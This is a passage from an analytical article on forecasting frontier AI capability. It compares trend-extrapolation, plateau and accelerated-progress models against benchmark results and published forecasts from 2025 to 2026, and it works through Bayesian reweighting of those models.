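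But the effect of a slowdown depends on the starting rate. If progress inside the companies had already doubled to 28 points a year, halving it would bring it back to 14. The public trend would then look steady, and a steady-progress forecast would succeed because the companies had agreed to slow down.

Pachocki makes a narrower proposal for common limits on pretraining, measured by pretraining loss. These would affect releases less at first, because developers can improve a model without lowering its pretraining loss, as OpenAI did between GPT-4o and o3. Forecasts of the release rate over the next few models should therefore change only slightly. The longer such a limit lasted, the more progress would depend on how much further RL could improve the same base models. If the companies relaxed the limit on agreed dates, several might have new models waiting, and releases would come in clusters.

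Under either proposal, progress in publicly released models might take months to slow. A company with an unreleased model four months ahead of its public one could keep releasing improvements for about four months after its research had stopped, so new releases would be a poor early check on whether companies were keeping the agreement. The same delay makes it hard to use Claude Fable 5.2 to judge the September endorsements. That model scored at the top of its forecast range in November, but Anthropic may have done much of the training before September.

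Agreeing in principle to slow down is also much easier than setting a limit that works. In a post quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, and that this would require companies in several countries to take part. If only some developers joined, the record would rise more slowly until an outsider caught up, and then the outsider's pace would matter more.

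### How far off are forecasts of release dates?

Developers' own statements are useful but vague. In February 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI would make o3 part of GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. In April he reversed this, saying OpenAI would release o3 in a couple of weeks and GPT-5 in a few months, partly because combining everything had been harder than expected and partly to ensure it had enough capacity. o3 came 12 days later and GPT-5 after four months, so the April forecast was right. A forecast based on the February statement would have missed the release of o3, which set records.

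Even a developer about to launch a model can misjudge how the release will go. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger GPT-5.6's release, but did not expect the government to approve customers one by one. Anthropic had planned to let subscribers try Fable 5 until 22 June, but had to withdraw it on 12 June.

A simple rule predicts that each gap between record-setting releases will equal the average of all the gaps before it. Applied from the third gap onward to releases between September 2024 and September 2026, the rule makes 12 predictions, which miss by 25 days on average. Half are within 17 days, but the prediction for o3 is 84 days too late and the one for GPT-6 Astra is 53 days too late. An error of 25 days is large for someone planning a product launch, but capability, which rises by 14 ECI points a year, gains only about one point in that time. That is less than the usual error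 in a model's score.

The wording of a forecasting question can matter as much as the forecasting method. A forecast that OpenAI would release GPT-5.6 by 30 June was nine days too early, unless a preview for about 20 companies counts as a release.

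## Which kind of model has forecast best?

Among forecasts written down in advance, those that extended the most recent trend have been the most accurate. Most others underestimated progress, and no plateau forecast for a specific date has occurred so far. Since June 2026 the frontier has probably moved somewhat faster than the steady-progress model predicted, but the size of the gap depends on how we correct for changes in the measuring scale.

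### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of results with predictions by superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events), the general public, AI experts and the heads of AI companies. He also scored himself, since he had joined LEAP, a panel that collects forecasts about AI, in August 2025.

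| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competition programming) score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
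| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem of Millennium Prize standing | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that anyone who had taken the leaders' six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well. For two of his own five panel forecasts, the result was above his interval. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, and most correctly expected no large effect on output or employment yet.

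The time horizon question shows how well a simple trend would have done. In August 2025, GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes. If that doubled every 210 days, the long-run rate for horizons at 50% success, it would reach about 2¼ hours by the end of 2026. If it doubled every 135 days, the rate in 2025, it would reach about 5¾ hours. Most forecasters predicted 3 hours, much closer to the long-run trend, while Todd's forecast nearly matched the 2025 trend and seemed on track in October. METR's switch to new tasks in January 2026 lengthened the newest models' horizons, so models may have reached 3 hours a little sooner because of it.

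The outcomes of these questions are correlated. If AI improves faster than expected, scores on mathematics and programming tests rise together, and revenue probably rises too. Six misses in the same direction are therefore closer to one or two pieces of evidence than to six. Progress also sped up shortly before the period began, which favours anyone inclined to forecast high, whatever their reasoning.

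AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports worse results for company leaders. Of the five prominent predictions it had settled by August 2026, only one, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. Three of the four misses were company leaders' predictions for the end of 2025: Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce. The ledger covers the most publicized claims, which are probably bolder than most. It also counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss, while Todd treats the same delay as a small error.

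### The 24-hour forecast

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of the year, a few hours more than the trend since 2019 implied. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40. The best measured model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. She revisited the forecast in March in *i underestimated ai capabilities again*.

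By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Of the 19 tasks in the set that would take a person more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once, including four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler from precise instructions. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

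She also gave a reason why long tasks might suddenly become easier. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, but a project lasting months often consists of many shorter jobs. Agents that could reliably finish 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She thought this probably wouldn't work completely, because dividing up a large project is also a long and difficult task.

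In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours, close to her January median. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach about 35 hours by the end of December, which is within her original range. The March guess of 100 hours looks about one and a half doublings too high.

But METR measured the 27 hours on a new set of tasks, and both of Cotra's forecasts were about tasks like the old ones. When METR last changed its tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%. If the horizon of November's best models would be 55% longer on the old tasks, it would be about 42 hours, just above Cotra's 80th percentile. To reach 100 hours, it would have to be 3.7 times as long, a much larger difference than any METR has found between versions of its tasks.

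The January forecast was therefore reasonable and may have been very good. The March revision was probably an overcorrection, since it relied partly on a measurement with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra herself warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally.

### Extending the capability index

Researchers can also back-test a forecasting method by hiding the later data and comparing the method's predictions with what happened. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to frontier capability scores up to September 2024 and extended it. AI models released after that date scored slightly higher than the line predicted.

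That is a good result for such a simple method, but it depends on the cut-off. A line through GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, drawn three months earlier, would have missed o1's score by 11 ECI points. Epoch AI cross-validated across many cut-offs and found that separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did better than a single straight line.

Ho and colleagues also made a real forecast in late 2025, which we can now check. They found that the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year on their scale, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67, and would reach about 4.4 units in October 2028. Their scale predates the ECI, but two models connect them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 on the old scale and 130 on the ECI, and GPT-5 scored 2.65 and 150, so one old unit is worth

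(150 − 130) / (2.65 − 1.81) ≈ 24 ECI points

The forecast rate was therefore about 13 ECI points a year, with an interval from 11 to 16. Working back along the line from October 2028 gives forecasts of about 161 for June 2026 and 166 for early November. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, or about 171 after correcting for changes in the scale. The forecast was nearly right after eight months and at least 5 points too low after thirteen.

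### Why trends beat judgement, and when they fail

Understanding the causes of progress may not be enough to forecast its speed. In March 2025, Todd argued that pretraining, RL, extra computation per answer and better software around the models would all keep working through 2028. So far he has been right about all four, but many of his numbers were too low. A fitted trend, however, includes the combined effect of every method, even those that outsiders have never heard of.

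Experts can usually name the obstacles ahead more easily than the solutions, because nobody has found the solutions yet. A trend measured over a period when researchers kept overcoming obstacles already reflects their usual rate of success.

People also misjudge progress on percentage scales. Todd hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. The first adds 0.71 to the log-odds of success on the logistic curve behind the ECI, and the second adds 0.81. A rise from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points will forecast far too little progress.

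Tr
end forecasts fail when the rate changes, because most of the data still reflects the old rate for some time. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of 2024 would last. Todd often forecast halfway between the two rates and underestimated progress. Cotra made a similar compromise in January 2026 and came close. Forecasting between two rates limits the error from choosing the wrong one, but it doesn't help forecasters tell which is right.

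A forecaster who waits for proof that progress has sped up will recognise the change late. In November 2026 the top of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval was about 6 points above its trend line. If the rate of progress had doubled from 14 points a year to 28 on 9 June, a typical new record would have stayed inside that interval until about the middle of November. The interval is wide for good reason, since a narrower one would raise false alarms whenever one model scored unusually well.

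Some questions have no trend to extend. Before 2026, for example, AI had solved no Millennium Prize problem. Todd gave a 7% chance of AI solving a major open problem by December 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making original discoveries. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the advance. Partial results would have been a better guide than the number of solved problems, but only to someone who knew how success on easier problems would carry over to harder ones.

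### From June to December 2026

All the main forecasting models can be tested on the same half-year. Claude Fable 5 set its record of 162.5 on 9 June. The steady-progress model adds 14 points a year to that record. Two faster versions use METR's estimates of the recent speed-up, which are 1.4 times for all developers and 1.9 times for Anthropic alone. The plateau model predicts almost no increase.

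| | 9 November 2026 | 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau from June | 163 | 163 |
| Steady, 14 points a year | 168 | 169 |
| 1.4 times as fast | 171 | 172 |
| 1.9 times as fast | 174 | 176 |
| Best published score | 174 | 173 |
| Best score, less 3 points for changes in the scale | 171 | 170 |

The November score is the one Bogaart and colleagues report for Claude Fable 5.2 at its release. The December column uses the top score on the index in late November.

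The correction is necessary because Epoch AI's scale changed during the test. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September, but by November Epoch AI scored the same model at 169. According to its *Our latest work*, Epoch AI changed its statistical method on 4 November, five days before Fable 5.2 came out.

The new method can't account for the whole shift. Bogaart and colleagues found that it moved scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. Claude Fable 5.1's score had already risen from 164 in early September to 166 in Mantell and Stewart's October newsletter, before the method changed. Epoch AI holds two scores fixed, at 130 and 150, but much higher scores can still spread out as new results come in.

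Perfect benchmark scores may add to the uncertainty. On a logistic curve, a score of 100% implies infinite capability, so an analyst must substitute a lower score. On a test as steep as ARC-AGI, substituting 99% places a model 22 points above the test's difficulty, while 99.9% places it 33 points above. Results from other tests moderate the final estimate, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) shows that the choice of substitute still affects it. The effect is probably largest for the newest models, which get the most perfect scores.

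One way to handle a scale that changes over time is to compare only scores published together, then add up the differences. On the September scores, GPT-6 Astra was about 3.5 points above Claude Fable 5. On the November scores, Claude Fable 5.2 was 5 points above Astra. The differences total about 8.5 points in 153 days, or about 20 points a year, 1.4 times the old rate.

A second index also shows the autumn's gains. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Fable 5.2. That 5-point gain took eleven weeks, whereas GPT-6 Astra had gained 6 points on GPT-5.6 Sol in eight weeks, so OpenAI's progress on this index did not accelerate within the autumn.

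A forecast of a plateau from June misses by at least 7 points. The 1.4-times rate stays within 3 points of the best score, with or without the correction, while the steady and 1.9-times rates each miss by 6 points in one of the four comparisons. This only weakly supports the 1.4-times rate, because a single model's score is uncertain by 2 or 3 points. The test was also easier for the two faster rates, because METR published the estimates behind them on 5 November, when most of the half-year had passed, whereas Epoch AI had drawn its steady line by early September.

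### Combining the models

A forecaster doesn't have to choose one model. Suppose that in June somebody gave the steady rate a weight of 50%, the 1.4-times rate 25%, the 1.9-times rate 15% and an immediate plateau 10%. These weights are a judgement, but a standard rule says how a new score should change them:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−½((s − f)/σ)²)

Here s is the score, f is what the model predicted, and σ is the typical forecast error. Epoch AI's 90% interval for November extended about 5 points either side of its centre, so σ is about 3. The results are then scaled to add up to 100%.

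| Model | Weight in June | After Fable 5.2, scored as 171 | After Fable 5.2, scored as 174 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau from June | 10% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Steady | 50% | 49% | 23% |
| 1.4 times as fast | 25% | 36% | 37% |
| 1.9 times as fast | 15% | 15% | 40% |

Correcting the scale by 3 points doubles the weight of the steady model. Checking whether an index has been revised is therefore as important as choosing the starting weights, and forecasters should note which version they used.

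The choice of models in the mixture also matters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament between AI forecasting bots and professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus. A team of the ten best bots almost matched the professionals, scoring −0.26 points per question, where 0 would be a tie. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Adding weak forecasters can therefore make a combined forecast less accurate. But the bots answered many questions, while models of AI progress have faced only a few good tests, so it would be rash to drop a model after a single miss.

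The forecaster can now predict the best ECI score on 9 May 2027, six months after Fable 5.2's release. On the November scale, Claude Fable 5's June score becomes about 165.5, and each rate continues from there. A sudden gain gets roughly 15%, because about one record in 20 has brought a new method as important as reasoning, and six months should bring three or four records. In this example, such a gain adds 7 points to the steady forecast, about the size of o1-mini's jump. The forecast of a plateau from June has failed, but a new plateau could start at any time, so it gets 5%. The forecaster divides the other 80% among the three rates in the proportions they had after the corrected score of 171.

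| Model | Weight | Best score on 9 May 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 40% | 178 |
| 1.4 times as fast | 28% | 183 |
| 1.9 times as fast | 12% | 190 |
| Sudden gain | 15% | 185 |
| Plateau from now | 5% | 174 |

The weighted average is 182. If each model typically misses by 3.5 points, the mixture gives an 80% range from about 175 to 189. The steady model alone gives 174 to 182. The extra width is on the upper side because about nine tenths of the other models' weight goes to faster progress. Forecasters who expect governments or companies to slow AI development should add another model with a lower rate.

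The date of the next record has to be forecast separately. On 5 December, 26 days had passed since Fable 5.2's release. With an average gap of 53 days between records, the constant-chance model gives a 66% probability of a new record by 31 January 2027, and the rising-chance model gives 82%. Anthropic and OpenAI have both set records since June, so neither company's schedule clearly determines the timing, and it is reasonable to weight the two forecasts equally, which gives 74%. Cutting that by a tenth, to allow for a government review or an agreement that holds models back, gives 67%. A prediction market on the same question could supply another estimate, if its definition of a release matches.

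The next record will probably be about 2 points higher than the last, whether it comes in December or February, because longer waits between records have not led to larger gains. The forecast for May depends on the rate of progress, since several releases will have come out by then.

Each new release should change both forecasts, because it restarts the wait for the next record and its score changes the weights on the capability models. Updating those weights on fixed dates is safest, because a forecaster who checks scores only on days when a model sets a record will overestimate the pace. In this example, a best score of 179 on 9 May would raise the steady model's weight from 40% to 66%. A score of 186 would cut it to 7%, leaving most of the weight on the models that assume a 1.4-times rate or a sudden gain.
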